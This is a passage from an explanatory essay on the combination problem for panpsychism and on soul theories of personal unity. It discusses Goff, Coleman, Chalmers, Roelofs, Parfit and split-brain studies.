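One response, similar to one Daniel Stoljar has suggested, is that the woman's experience represents something smooth without being smooth itself, just as a description of a smooth curtain need not be smooth. Chalmers answers that experiences still resemble and differ from one another as the things they represent do. Seeing one shade of red is more like seeing a neighbouring shade than like seeing green, and panpsychists have to explain that pattern too.

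A related objection is that if billions of experiences made up the woman's view of the curtain, she ought to notice them. Chalmers thinks panpsychists can reply that introspection might fully reveal what it is like to see red without revealing what makes up this particular instance of seeing red. That explains why she doesn't notice the small experiences, but not why they add up to something smooth.

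Chalmers regards the mismatch as one of the more powerful arguments against constitutive Russellian panpsychism, although it has received relatively little attention. It is harder to evade than the palette problem. Panpsychists can posit basic qualities unlike any that people know, but if those qualities underlie physical properties, physics limits their structure. Chalmers thinks the most promising reply is that experience matches the way the brain organises information. Panpsychists would then have to explain why particles' experiences combine to match that organisation.

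### Which versions are in trouble?

| View | Subjects | Qualities | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutive micropsychism, Russellian | Must add up to a new subject | A few must yield all the rest | Must match physics, yet yield human experience |
| Constitutive micropsychism, not Russellian | Must add up to a new subject | Can be numerous from the start | Need not match physics |
| Emergentist panpsychism | New ones arise by law | New ones can arise by law | Can arise by law |
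| Constitutive cosmopsychism | One must yield many | Human qualities must come from cosmic ones | Human structure must come from cosmic structure |
| Panprotopsychism, Russellian | Must come from things that are not subjects | A few must yield all the rest | Must match physics, yet yield human experience |

Constitutive panpsychists can make the problems of quality and structure easier by dropping the claim that basic experiences underlie physical properties, but then they have trouble explaining how those experiences affect anything. Emergentists avoid all three problems by treating a human mind as a new fundamental thing. Soul theorists avoid them too, since they usually say that a subject has no parts. Chalmers notes that emergentism shares some of the drawbacks of believing in souls, including many additional fundamental things.

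Siddharth (2024) observes in *Are composite subjects possible?* that, strictly speaking, only micropsychists have to combine subjects, while cosmopsychists have an analogous "de-combination" problem, which Chalmers thinks is just as hard. If Coleman is right that one point of view cannot be part of another, his argument also counts against cosmopsychism, because the concert-goer's narrow perspective could not be part of a cosmic one. The argument does not apply to Coleman's own panqualityism, which holds that the basic qualities belong to no subject. But he then has to explain how a subject arises at all, and Chalmers's awareness zombies are an objection to his explanation.

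### False, incomplete or no better off?

The combination problem may yet refute constitutive panpsychism, but not panpsychism in general, since emergentists can accept everything James said about the hundred feelings. Even against the constitutive view, Coleman's argument depends on the claim that a mind cannot have parts hidden from it, and the strengthened version of Goff's depends on how far we can trust our ability to conceive of experiences we know nothing about.

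Mendelovici thinks every theory of mind faces a version of this problem. Physicalists and dualists also have to explain how the woman experiences the red and the note together, and how someone who can think of Lisa, of loving and of Sally can think that Lisa loves Sally rather than just run through a list. She suggests that we don't know some key facts about how mental states combine. If so, panpsychists' failure to explain it does not refute them. That seems right, but her comparison is less convincing for subjects than for qualities and structure. The woman's seeing and hearing already belong to one person, and physicalists don't have to explain how that person is made out of other subjects.

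The gap in panpsychists' explanation also matters more to them than similar gaps do to their rivals, because many panpsychists believe in conscious particles in order to explain human consciousness. In an earlier paper, *Combination for Panpsychists*, Coleman acknowledged that panpsychists would call their gap less daunting than the physicalist's, since only physicalists have to get experience from something that has none. But he wrote that panpsychists' view "loses its edge" if they cannot explain how small experiences combine.

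Goff argued in 2009 that panpsychists could fill the gap only with additions that their rivals could use with fewer assumptions. If special laws connect the particles' experiences with the woman's, similar laws could connect ordinary brain states with her experience, as property dualists believe. If her experience follows necessarily from the particles' experiences in a way that nobody could work out, physicalists can say that it follows from her brain states in the same way. In *How Exactly Does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?* (2024), Goff still accepts that the standard forms of panpsychism seem to face versions of the problems that trouble physicalists and dualists, but he now proposes a hybrid that he thinks avoids them.

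The constitutive versions of panpsychism therefore currently explain human experience no better than physicalism does, and they posit much more consciousness. This does not refute the intrinsic nature argument. Coleman concedes that panpsychists who rely on that argument might escape his criticism, but he considers it far more controversial than the complaint that physicalists cannot account for consciousness.

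## Can panpsychists solve the combination problem?

A complete answer would have to explain how there comes to be one subject who both sees the red curtain and hears the oboe, where the red and the sound come from, and why her experience has the structure it does. Most proposals focus on the first of these. Some panpsychists try to show how small minds could make up a large one, while others change the theory so that they don't have to.

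### Phenomenal bonding

In *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, Goff still accepts that subjects do not sum merely by existing, but he thinks they might sum if they are related in the right way, just as engine parts form an engine only when they are properly connected. If subject S₁ sees red and subject S₂ hears a note, it doesn't follow that there is a third subject, S₃, who does both. But it might follow if S₁ also stood in some relation R to S₂, which Goff calls phenomenal bonding.

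The concert-goer's fragmented twin has all the spatial and causal relations that physicists describe, yet it seems conceivable that no single subject there both sees and hears. So R must be either a further relation or the hidden nature of a familiar one. Goff thinks humans are badly placed to discover what it is. Physicists describe only mathematical and causal structure, and introspection reveals only one subject, so nobody observes how one subject relates to another. We can still think of R as whatever relation makes subjects produce a further subject. Goff believes R exists because he thinks panpsychism is attractive enough on other grounds.

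Our ignorance about R may deprive panpsychists of a reason to believe in conscious particles, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Solutions to the Subject-Summing Problem*. If all we know about R is that it produces a conscious whole, it might do so by joining things that are not conscious. Panpsychists would then have to rely on the intrinsic nature argument.

Barry Dainton and Gregory Miller think we do know what the relation is. It is co-consciousness, which bundle theorists already use to explain what makes experiences belong to one mind. This gives bonding theorists a positive concept of R. However, we are acquainted with co-consciousness only within a single mind, and panpsychists need it to hold between the experiences of different subjects. Coleman complains in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism* that calling the particles' experiences co-conscious only describes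 the result that needed explaining. Siddharth argued in *Against Phenomenal Bonding* (2021) that the proposal does not answer the argument that subjects cannot sum. Miller replied in 2022, and in 2024 Siddharth wrote that proposed solutions often rest on a misunderstanding of the problem.

Bonding theorists also have to say which subjects the relation joins. Chalmers points out that co-consciousness seems transitive, meaning that if one experience is co-conscious with a second, and the second with a third, the first is co-conscious with the third. If nearby particles stand in this relation, it may join everything in the universe into one gigantic subject. If the relation is not transitive, there will be a great many fragmentary subjects, and it is hard to see why any of them should match a human being.

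Goff accepts a view at least as strange, concluding that the simplest answer is that subjects always combine. He suggests that bonding is what spatial relations are in themselves, so one person's nose, another person's teeth and the planet Venus would jointly produce a conscious subject. He rejects the common-sense view that particles form a subject only when they form an organism or a brain. There is no exact moment at which a sperm and an egg become a zygote, so on that view there would sometimes be no fact about whether a subject exists. The word "tall" can be vague in this way because nobody has decided which exact height a tall person must have. Goff thinks panpsychists can't treat "conscious" the same way, because they usually believe that we know what consciousness is by having it, and we don't find a range of slightly different properties that the word might stand for.

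This implies too many subjects. The concert-goer's brain is a subject, but so is her brain without one of its neurons, and so is her brain together with her chair. Bonding also doesn't explain her experience of a smooth red curtain. If the bonding relation is spatial, we should expect her experience to be laid out like the matter in her brain.

Goff considers the combination problem insoluble for constitutive panpsychism, and he does not offer bonding as a defence of that view. He claims only that bonded subjects would guarantee a further subject, just as an all-powerful God's willing there to be light would guarantee light. The light would not consist in God's willing it, and the concert-goer's mind would likewise be something over and above the small minds that produced it.

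### Sharing experiences

Roelofs proposes that a brain might have experiences in the way that a chair has weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with a 40-pound office chair that has 20 pounds in its base and 20 in its seat. The chair's weight is just the weight of its parts, so adding the two together would count the same weight twice. Similarly, the concert-goer's experiences would be the same experiences that the parts of her brain have, and her brain would count as a subject because it has experiences. James's hundred-and-first feeling would not be a new feeling.

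Roelofs suggests that wholes in general inherit certain properties from their parts. Some philosophers with no interest in panpsychism think that a whole is nearly identical with its parts, which would make such inheritance unsurprising. If inheritance is a necessary truth, a body with conscious particles must be conscious, so Goff's microexperiential zombies are contradictory. Critics will reply that these zombies are conceivable, so inheritance is not a necessary truth. Chalmers thinks Roelofs would have to posit necessities that no amount of reasoning could reveal, and panpsychists usually object when physicalists do that.

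Sharing fits well with the reply to Coleman that a whole need not have the limits of its parts. The comparison with weight is less helpful for explaining unity. A chair's weight is just the sum of its parts' weights, but the concert-goer experiences the red and the note together, as well as experiencing each. Inheritance alone doesn't explain this, so Roelofs may also need something like co-consciousness.

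He must also decide which wholes inherit the experiences of their parts. If all of them do, an audience has every experience that its members have. Goff mentions Roelofs as an exception to the common assumption that some large systems are not conscious. If only some wholes inherit experiences, they must meet a further condition, and panpsychists have to explain why meeting it makes a difference. A panpsychist could instead treat inheritance as a basic law of nature. This avoids claiming that the zombies are impossible, but it gives up the idea that facts about particles are enough to account for a human mind.

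### Fusion

Coleman's early paper on combination, *Mental Chemistry*, contrasts a pile of bricks with a lasagne. The bricks don't change one another, but in the lasagne the wine changes the tomatoes, the sauce soaks into the beef, and the dish has a taste that none of the ingredients had. Coleman thought James was wrong to treat feelings like bricks, and hoped that small experiences might change one another and form a unity. He later concluded that small subjects could not survive inside a larger one.

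Fusion theorists accept that conclusion and deny that the small subjects remain within the larger one. William Seager holds that particles cease to exist when they fuse into a larger subject. In Hedda Hassel Mørch's version, the particles come to depend on the whole they produced. On either view, the woman's brain contains one subject, rather than the many it would contain under Goff's bonding theory, so no small point of view has to fit inside hers.

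As Coleman pointed out, small subjects that vanish in this way are causes of the woman's mind, not parts of it. Her mind is therefore a new fundamental thing. Mørch hopes to make its appearance partly intelligible, and so less of a brute fact than a property dualist's law. But she is still explaining how the small subjects produce the woman's mind, and that mind is still fundamental.

Goff adds a difficulty about what happens to the particles' properties. If they pass unchanged to the new subject, her experience would be a large number of pinpricks of consciousness felt all at once, none of them an experience of a curtain. On the Russellian view, these properties include mass and charge, so if they change, we would expect matter in a conscious brain to behave differently from matter elsewhere, which nobody has observed. Fusion theorists also need something in physics that corresponds to the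 fusion, since particles in a brain do not ordinarily appear to merge. For this reason, some panpsychists have turned to quantum mechanics.

### Entangled brains

When two particles are entangled, the pair can have properties that don't derive from properties of each particle. The standard example concerns spin, a property of particles that always has one of two values, "up" or "down", when someone measures an electron's along a given direction. Two electrons can be in the state

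(|↑↓⟩ − |↓↑⟩) / √2

in which measurements along the same direction always give opposite results. The total spin is definitely zero, although neither electron has a definite spin of its own.

Gambini and Pullin (2025), in *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism*, use entanglement to answer all three parts of the combination problem. They attribute simple "proto-subjects" to physical systems and hold that two of these become one when they are entangled. They point out that describing *n* entangled particles with spin can take 2ⁿ independent numbers, so twenty particles could need about a million. They think this abundance of new states could account for the variety of human experience. They acknowledge that their view is non-constitutive, meaning that the experience of the whole is not grounded in that of the parts.

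Entanglement may show that nature contains the kind of wholes that fusion theorists need. It doesn't show that such a whole is a subject, and describing its state with a million numbers doesn't explain why any state looks red. Entanglement is also too common to distinguish brains from other matter. Gambini and Pullin say that it is the norm wherever things interact, and that even the electrons in an ordinary atom are entangled. But in warm, wet surroundings like a brain's, contact with the environment usually destroys entanglement's observable effects through a process called decoherence. Their theory therefore requires a large entangled system that survives in the brain and affects the firing of neurons. *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe* (Gambini 2025) makes the case conditional on finding such a system.

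Gambini also argues that the mismatch between smooth experience and a granular brain disappears, because an entangled system has only global properties. That might explain why the curtain appears to have no gaps, but it doesn't explain the layout of the scene. For that, he appeals to natural selection, which favours animals with well-organised perceptions. Selection can explain why a useful structure spread once it existed, but not how an entangled state comes to have the structure of a visual field. Chalmers regards explaining that structure as perhaps the biggest difficulty for quantum versions of panpsychism.

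In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, Wiest (2025) is more confident that the brain contains the right kind of state, which he places in microtubules, protein tubes inside neurons and other cells. In his laboratory, rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took longer to lose consciousness under the anaesthetic isoflurane. This is evidence that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but they could do so without any lasting entanglement. Wiest also cites brain scans that the researchers who conducted them interpreted as a sign of entanglement, and acknowledges that another author has challenged this interpretation. The physicist Max Tegmark made an influential estimate which implied that quantum states in the brain would decay too quickly to matter. Wiest replies that Tegmark treated the brain as if it were in thermal equilibrium, but living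 brains are not in equilibrium.

More direct tests are possible. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* predicts that ordinary doses of anaesthetics should reversibly weaken a cooperative glow that researchers have measured in microtubules, and proposes an experiment to test this. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, a review, observes that entanglement resembles the unity of a conscious scene whether or not any exists in the brain, so the resemblance is not evidence that it does.

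### Starting with the universe

Cosmopsychists don't have to build subjects out of smaller ones, because they start with a single subject, the universe. They also avoid what *Panpsychism and Cosmopsychism* calls the problem of infinite decomposition. If every piece of matter has smaller parts, micropsychists never arrive at the basic subjects from which everything else is supposed to follow. Yujin Nagasawa and Khai Wager argue that cosmopsychism also helps explain why experience is smooth, since a cosmic mind doesn't have to be built from tiny pieces.

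Cosmopsychists still face what Albahari named the decombination problem. A conscious universe with no conscious people in it seems as easy to conceive of as Goff's zombies. Miller argues in *Can Subjects Be Proper Parts of Subjects?* that this problem is equivalent to the combination problem, because on both views some subjects are parts of others. If he is right, cosmopsychists don't escape the combination problem by starting with the universe instead of its parts.

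Miller suggests distinguishing absolute from relative unity. In a cosmic mind, the woman's experience of the note would presumably be unified with the oboist's experience of playing it, although neither of them is aware of any connection. If unity is relative, the two experiences might be unified for the universe but not for either person. This removes an apparent contradiction, but cosmopsychists still have to explain why there should be anyone for whom only some of the universe's experiences are unified.

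Itay Shani concedes to Coleman that facts about one subject can never fully account for the existence of another, and settles for a partial explanation. On his view, people can have experiences and points of view because the universe already has both. That makes a conscious organism less surprising than it would be in a wholly unconscious world. But it explains only why there could be subjects like the concert-goer, not why there is one, which is what the combination problem was about. In *Non-Constitutive Cosmopsychism*, Petersen (2021) also responds to decombination by looking for an alternative to constitutive cosmopsychism.

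Another objection is that a universe that has everyone's thoughts would apparently hold contradictory beliefs. If one listener believes that the oboe is sharp and another believes that it is flat, the universe would believe both. A cosmopsychist could accept this, since they have already allowed that the cosmic mind may be a mess. Goff prefers to deny that the universe has human thoughts.

### Experiences on loan

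In the paper where he proposes his hybrid, Goff says that new subjects come into existence according to basic laws of nature, but that their experiences previously belonged to the universe. He imagines a witch who gets rid of her headaches by passing them on to a stranger. The stranger gets the very same headaches, not new ones just like them. In Goff's theory, a person likewise takes over part of the universe's experience and gives it back at death.

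Goff holds that the fields of physics, which fill all of space, are extremely complex experiences that the universe has. Two kinds of law then account for the concert-goer. A localisation law determines where and when a new subject appears, and a thinning law determines which aspects of the universe's experience pass to her. To explain thinning, Goff imagines someone who sees a lake with trees around it and birds overhead. After part of this experience is transferred, that person sees only the lake and somebody else sees only the trees and birds. The concert-goer receives a very selective version of what the universe experiences in the region of her brain, without the details of cells and molecules. Goff leaves the exact laws to future science, but illustrates them with a modified form of integrated information theory.

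The hybrid goes further than bonding or fusion in explaining the structure of experience. Goff considers a version that starts with particles and rejects it, because experiences can be arranged in a certain way without anyone experiencing that arrangement. If the brain states underlying a pain, an itch and a buzzing sound lay in a circle, nobody would thereby experience a circle. The universe's experience, by contrast, already includes the relations between things, so a thinned-out version of that experience can include some of them too. Because the fields do not change when a new subject appears, a conscious brain should obey the same physical laws as anything else. Goff thinks this answers the objection that nobody has found signs of emergent minds in the behaviour of brains.

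Goff's proposal requires special laws. He says correctly that, given these laws, it is inconceivable that the right conditions should hold and no local subject exist. But a property dualist can say the same about laws that connect brain states with pains. Goff's laws would also have to pick out complicated patterns of information, so they look like the "nomological danglers" that Feigl complained about. Goff replies that dualists need two fundamentally different kinds of property, whereas he needs only experiences.

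It is also unclear whether Goff can keep new qualities out of his theory. He holds that the universe never has the thinned kind of consciousness that humans have. If the pain of a burn was already an aspect of the universe's experience, then the universe contains something that hurts before any person feels it. If the pain arises only through thinning, then a new quality has emerged along with the new subject. Goff would presumably take the first option and say that the pain was already there, just as the lake was already part of the wider view. This is easy to accept about the lake, which looks much the same without the birds, but it is harder to accept that pain was already present in fields whose structure is unlike anything people feel.

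### Qualities without subjects

Coleman's panqualityism removes small subjects, so he has to explain how anyone becomes aware of the basic qualities. *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism* adapts David Rosenthal's theory that a mental state is conscious when its owner has the right kind of thought about it. For Coleman, the concert-goer becomes aware of redness when her brain represents the redness that is already in it.

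These representations also help explain why her experience is limited and why it seems smooth. She is aware only of the qualities that her brain represents, so the qualities in her liver, or in the person sitting next to her, are not part of her experience. The brain can also represent many separate instances of red as one continuous expanse. Coleman notes that panpsychists could use this mechanism too, but then the awareness they attribute to particles would not help explain hers.

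He admits that qualities are very difficult to combine. The Roman poet Lucretius observed that a perfumer has to start with an odourless oil, because an oil with its own scent would taint the perfume. Basic qualities seem to raise the same problem, because if they survive in whatever they make up, they should appear in both the smell of roses and the blue of the sky. Making the basic qualities almost neutral would reduce this contamination, but would leave it unclear where vivid colours and smells come from.

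Chalmers's awareness zombies, which have our qualities and our organisation but no awareness, are a problem for the other half of the theory. Coleman replies that Chalmers assumes awareness has a feel of its own. Coleman admits that if it did, thoughts about qualities could not supply it. But when he attends to his awareness of red, he finds only the red. He thinks people infer that they are aware from the fact that qualities are present to them, as a television viewer can infer that there is a camera without seeing it. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel reports that awareness adds a faint feeling to every experience. Coleman cannot find this feeling, and suspects that people who report it are noticing something else, such as the feel of thinking "I am aware".

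This is a good reply to the argument as Chalmers states it, but the zombies may lack something other than a feeling. Coleman describes awareness as the presence of qualities to someone. He already believes that redness can exist without being present to anybody, and it is hard to see why adding a thought about the redness should change this. Rosenthal's critics similarly object that an unconscious thought about an unconscious state does not produce a conscious one. Coleman maintains that a zombie argument works only if we imagine some quality to be missing, but his own theory requires that we can conceive of all the qualities being present without awareness.

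### Towards dualism or towards physicalism

The proposals that do most to ease the problem of subjects treat human subjects as fundamental. Fusion theorists say that a new subject replaces the old ones or takes priority over them. Gambini and Pullin say that the human subject belongs to an irreducible entangled whole, and in Goff's hybrid view a law brings that subject into existence. In this respect, these proposals resemble Hasker's emergent dualism, in which a brain produces a new individual.

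Goff replies to the charge that his hybrid is dualism by saying that the new subject occupies a place in space and has only properties that belong to physical fields, so he would call it a physical object. He thinks the label matters less than whether the theory avoids dualism's traditional problems. Hasker, by contrast, thinks the new individual is immaterial. Despite this difference, Goff faces questions that people usually put to believers in souls. If the system that supports a subject split into two equal halves, each able to support a subject, would the original person be one of the two resulting people, or neither? Goff allows that there may be no principled way to decide.

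Panpsychists who hold that human minds are not fundamental have to rely on a bonding relation or a principle of inheritance that nobody has shown to be sufficient. Coleman also holds that human minds are not fundamental, but he explains awareness functionally, which moves his theory towards physicalism. Chalmers thinks the best hope may be to combine several approaches, for example by using bonding to explain subjects and the brain's organisation of information to explain structure, but he doubts whether they would all work together.

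| Proposal | What it helps with | Main cost | Are human subjects fundamental? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenomenal bonding | One subject from many | An unexplained relation, and possibly far too many subjects | No on the constitutive version; Goff treats them as something over and above their parts |
| Shared experiences | Avoids adding new experiences to those of the parts | A disputed principle of inheritance, with unity still unexplained | No, unless inheritance needs a special law |
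| Fusion | Leaves no small points of view inside a large one | Small subjects must vanish or become dependent, with no clear sign of this in the brain | Yes |
| Quantum panprotopsychism | Gives fusion a possible physical basis | Needs lasting entanglement in the brain, and does not explain the layout of experience | Yes, as entangled wholes |
| Constitutive cosmopsychism | Needs no basic small subjects, and may help with smoothness | One subject must yield many | No |
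| Hybrid cosmopsychism | Subjects and structure, without changing the laws of physics | Special laws for producing subjects and thinning experience | Yes, though their experiences are not new |
| Panqualityism | Removes small subjects, and helps with limits and smoothness | Awareness must come from thoughts about unfelt qualities | No |

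## Do souls explain the unity of a person better?

On most soul theories, the concert-goer who sees the red curtain and hears the oboe is a single immaterial subject with no parts, so there is no need to explain how smaller minds combined to form her. William Hasker uses the unity of experience to argue that such a subject exists. One subject has the whole of a person's visual experience at any moment, so he thinks it must function as a whole. A brain functions as a system of parts, so he concludes that the subject is not the brain. According to Spackman, E. J. Lowe objects that arguments of this kind assume that a person has no parts. The objection is telling because Lowe himself accepts that assumption. A physicalist will say that a system of parts can have a unified experience, and Hasker needs an independent reason to deny it.

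### Two philosophers and no third mind

In *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind*, Barnett (2008) asks what it was like to be Descartes as he wrote the *Meditations*, or Thomas Hobbes as he fled the English Civil War. Both questions make sense, but his next question, what it was like to be the pair of them, seems absurd. If two people pinch their own arms, each feels something, but the pair feels nothing.

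Barnett considers several explanations for this reaction. Having too few parts doesn't seem to be the problem, since the whole population of the Earth seems no more capable of being conscious than a pair of people. It is hard to imagine every human in agony while their collection is in bliss. Having conscious parts doesn't seem to be the problem either, since a pair of carrots seems just as incapable of feeling. To test whether the parts have to interact as the parts of a brain do, Barnett imagines shrinking Descartes and Hobbes and putting them inside the skull of the mathematician Pierre de Fermat, where each does the work of one half of the brain. When someone pinches Fermat's arm, Descartes notifies Hobbes, and Fermat's mouth says "Stop that!" Fermat might still be conscious, but it seems as absurd as before that the pair is. It seems just as absurd if the two men are arranged into a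 structure, such as a human throne.

A human body has many parts of the right kind in the right arrangement. Barnett imagines looking at one through magic goggles that reveal its particles, separated by relatively vast distances. It would look like a galaxy, and he finds it no easier to believe that this system is conscious than that a galaxy is. He concludes that we ordinarily conceive of a conscious being as something without parts. He thinks we readily call bodies conscious only because they look like solid blobs, or because we mean that a conscious being occupies them.

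The goggles are the weakest part of the argument. A body seen as a cloud of particles doesn't look able to digest food either, but it can. The reaction to pairs also has another explanation. *The Naive Topology of the Conscious Subject* (Madden 2012) argues that we expect a conscious being to be in one connected piece, which allows it to have parts. This would explain why scattered things seem unable to feel, and why a body seems less likely to be conscious when the goggles show it in pieces. The dispute matters because, as *Consciousness and Topology* (Mills 2020) observes, almost all materialist accounts of what we are would be false if conscious beings could not have parts.

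In 2008 Barnett claimed only that we ordinarily think of subjects as simple, although he has also argued that they really are. He thought many famous intuitions come from this conception, including the intuition that zombies are possible. A strong argument that conscious beings can have parts would therefore be a reason to distrust those intuitions too. Even if subjects are simple, they need not be immaterial, because an electron has no known parts. Soul theorists can reasonably reply that no single particle in a brain seems to be a person. But an emergentist panpsychist can also believe in a new subject without parts. The intuition about pairs counts mainly against constitutive panpsychism, which requires many subjects to make up another one.

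### Could Jones have 85 per cent existed?

Another argument for a simple subject, published by Geoffrey Madell in 1981 and developed by Howard Robinson, concerns how a thing might have begun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces it with the example of a wooden table. A carpenter could have made the same table with 5 per cent of the wood different, but could not have made it out of ice. If a quarter of the wood had been different, there might be no clear answer to whether it would have been the same table. Once we know how much wood the two tables would share, there is nothing more to discover about whether they would be the same.

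Bodies are like tables in this respect. Suppose some molecules in the sperm from which a man called Jones developed had been different. For some amount of difference, there is no fact about whether the resulting body would have been his. Jones can still wonder whether he himself would have existed.

1. In some cases, there is no fact about whether the body would have been Jones's, only a degree of overlap.
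2. Jones could not have existed to a degree. Jones2's life might have been exactly like his, but it makes no sense to say that 85 per cent of the experiences in it would have been Jones's own, or that he would have been only 85 per cent present for all of them.
3. Whether Jones would have existed is still a real question, with a definite answer even if nobody could know it.
4. Anything that essentially has parts allows overlap by degrees, and so allows cases with no definite answer.
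5. So Jones has no parts, and since his body is highly complex, he is not his body.

The third step needs the most support. Robinson's side asks us to suppose that Jones discovers he was originally one of twins, and that the other embryo died soon after the two separated. He might feel guiltily grateful that his half was not the one that died. There seems to be a fact for him to be grateful about, and it is hard to see where cases with such a fact would end and cases without one would begin.

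This example is not enough to support the argument. There is also a definite answer about the table made of ice, but it doesn't follow that there is one about every table in between. The facts about Jones could also become gradually less definite, unless subjects are special in some way, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

### Parfit's reply

Derek Parfit thought that "Would that be me?" could be an empty question. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he compared people with clubs. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. Someone who knows all this but can't say whether it is the same club isn't missing any information. Parfit also imagined surgeons gradually replacing a person's cells until the result was someone just like Greta Garbo. He found it hard to believe that replacing one particular cell would end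 one person's existence and begin another's. A soul theorist has to believe that there is such a cell, or that the original person would still exist at the end, with Garbo's body, character and apparent memories.

Parfit can accept that nobody could be 85 per cent present for an experience. Jones2 would be fully conscious, and it would be indeterminate only whether Jones2 was Jones. The objection to partial presence therefore counts against the claim that Jones might partly exist, but not against the claim that there is no answer to whether Jones2 is Jones.

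This is harder to accept about one's own future. A man who learns that somebody will be in pain tomorrow, and that it is indeterminate whether that person will be him, doesn't know whether to dread it. Parfit replied that identity is not what matters in survival. Suppose surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, and two people wake up with his memories and character. He can't be both of them, because they are two people. But he would have survived if only one transplant had succeeded, and his relation to each person is as close as it would have been then. Parfit concluded that dividing is not as bad as dying, even if the man is neither of the two people.

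Swinburne thinks there must be a fact about which of them, if either, is the original man, even if no evidence could reveal it. This view is consistent, and many people find it natural. But it appeals to them because they are convinced that personal identity is always definite, and Parfit was asking people to give up that conviction. The encyclopedia calls the long debate about identity through time an "inconclusive clash of intuitions", and the argument from origins doesn't seem to settle it.

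### What makes a soul one thing?

Panpsychists have to explain what makes many small subjects into one, so it is fair to ask soul theorists what makes a soul one thing. One answer is that a soul consists of immaterial stuff, but then the unity of experience is as puzzling for a soul as it is for a brain. It is also unclear why this stuff would be immaterial rather than a strange kind of matter. A soul theorist can reply that the stuff is fundamentally mental, but if it has no nature apart from its experiences, calling it "stuff" does not help explain what unifies them.

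Descartes thought a soul was simply a conscious thing, with nothing underneath the consciousness, so he had to deny that people are ever unconscious. Swinburne thinks a soul can stop existing during dreamless sleep and start again, which raises the question of what makes the morning's soul the same as last night's. If it is the same soul because it has the same brain or memories, then the brain or memories explain why the person is the same, which the soul was supposed to explain. If nothing makes it the same soul, its identity has no explanation.

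Another possibility is that each person has a series of souls, with a new one after every break in consciousness. This is close to the bundle theory. Immanuel Kant pointed out in the eighteenth century that one substance might pass its whole state to the next, as a moving ball passes its motion to another, and the last substance would then remember all the earlier states as its own. Robinson has suggested instead that the self does not exist in ordinary time the way its experiences do, so a gap between experiences need not be a gap in its existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as even more speculative than the other replies.

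A more modest reply is that a sleeping soul keeps its capacity for consciousness. We usually think of sleeping people this way, but a sleeping person has a brain that explains why she can wake up. If some hidden feature explains the soul's capacity, there is more to the soul than consciousness, and we can ask what unifies the soul.

Foster avoids these questions by refusing to analyse the subject of experience. He thought even Descartes still treated the soul too much like a physical object, by trying to identify what it was made of. Every theory has to treat something as basic, so Foster is entitled to treat subjects that way. But then he doesn't explain their unity any more than the panpsychist does.

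### Where souls come from

The encyclopedia lists the origin of souls, in both gestation and evolution, as an important challenge for dualists. The argument about Jones makes the challenge harder, because if a subject can't partly exist, it can't come into existence gradually. There must then be a sharp boundary between an embryo without a soul and an embryo with one.

Human development offers no obvious place for this boundary. Fertilisation takes many hours, and an embryo can still divide into identical twins for roughly two weeks afterwards. If the embryo had a soul from the start, either one twin keeps that soul and the other gets a new one, or the original soul is lost. Aquinas thought the human soul arrived later, when the body had developed enough to receive it, but the nervous system also develops gradually. Evolution raises the same problem, because the first animal with a soul presumably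 had parents whose nervous systems were almost exactly like its own.

Aquinas believed that God creates each human soul directly. If so, God could choose the precise moment to create a soul, and could give a particular body Jones's soul instead of someone else's. But this doesn't let anyone predict when a body will have a soul, and a soul theorist who doesn't believe in God can't use the explanation.

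Hasker's view that a brain produces a soul when it becomes complex enough fits evolution more easily, because simpler brains might produce simpler souls. But he still needs a law under which brains produce souls only above some threshold. That law also seems too general to account for Jones in particular. It might guarantee that a certain kind of brain produces a soul, but nothing about that kind of brain would determine which soul it produces. The identity of the soul is central to Madell and Robinson's argument.

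Emergentist panpsychists also need a law that determines when new subjects appear. Constitutive panpsychists don't have to find a first moment of consciousness, since they think matter was always conscious. But they still have to explain when an embryo's matter becomes a human subject, and Goff's worry about vague boundaries applies to this question too.

### Cutting the connection between hemispheres

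Surgeons have treated some cases of severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each half receives information from the opposite side of the visual field and mostly controls the opposite hand, and the left half usually controls speech. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, describe a classic result in which the word "hot" appears on a patient's left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports seeing only "dog", but the left hand draws a fire, so neither half of the brain combines the words into "hot dog".

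Many researchers concluded that split-brain patients have two minds. But *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) points out that the patients behave normally in company and say they feel unchanged. *Split brain* (Yair Pinto and colleagues, 2017) challenged the two-minds view by studying two patients whose scans confirmed that surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. Neither could compare objects on opposite sides of the visual field. But both noticed objects anywhere in it and identified them well above chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech. This was true even when they were highly confident, which the researchers took as a sign of conscious perception. They concluded that the surgery had divided perception but left one conscious perceiver.

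In *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) tested one patient, DDC, more closely. They showed him two shapes for 0.12 seconds and asked whether they were the same. When the shapes were on opposite sides, he did no better than chance, yet he was highly confident on 52 per cent of trials, compared with 21 per cent when both shapes were on one side. In another experiment, DDC saw a square or a circle, then either an X or a question mark. After a question mark, he had to name the earlier shape. When the shape and the question mark appeared on opposite sides, he was right 68.7 per cent of the time, well above chance. The researchers suggest that conscious, deliberate processing remains unified in such patients and that only automatic processing is split.

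Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) think results like those from 2017 could instead come from cross-cueing, in which one half of the brain gives the other a hint, for example through a slight movement of the eyes or face. Pinto and colleagues reply that such hints could carry only about one bit of information, too little for most of the 2017 tasks. But one bit is enough to distinguish a square from a circle, so DDC's success in the later experiment doesn't rule out cross-cueing. According to Discover, the two patients in the 2017 study had also undergone surgery decades earlier, so their brains might have found other ways to share information.

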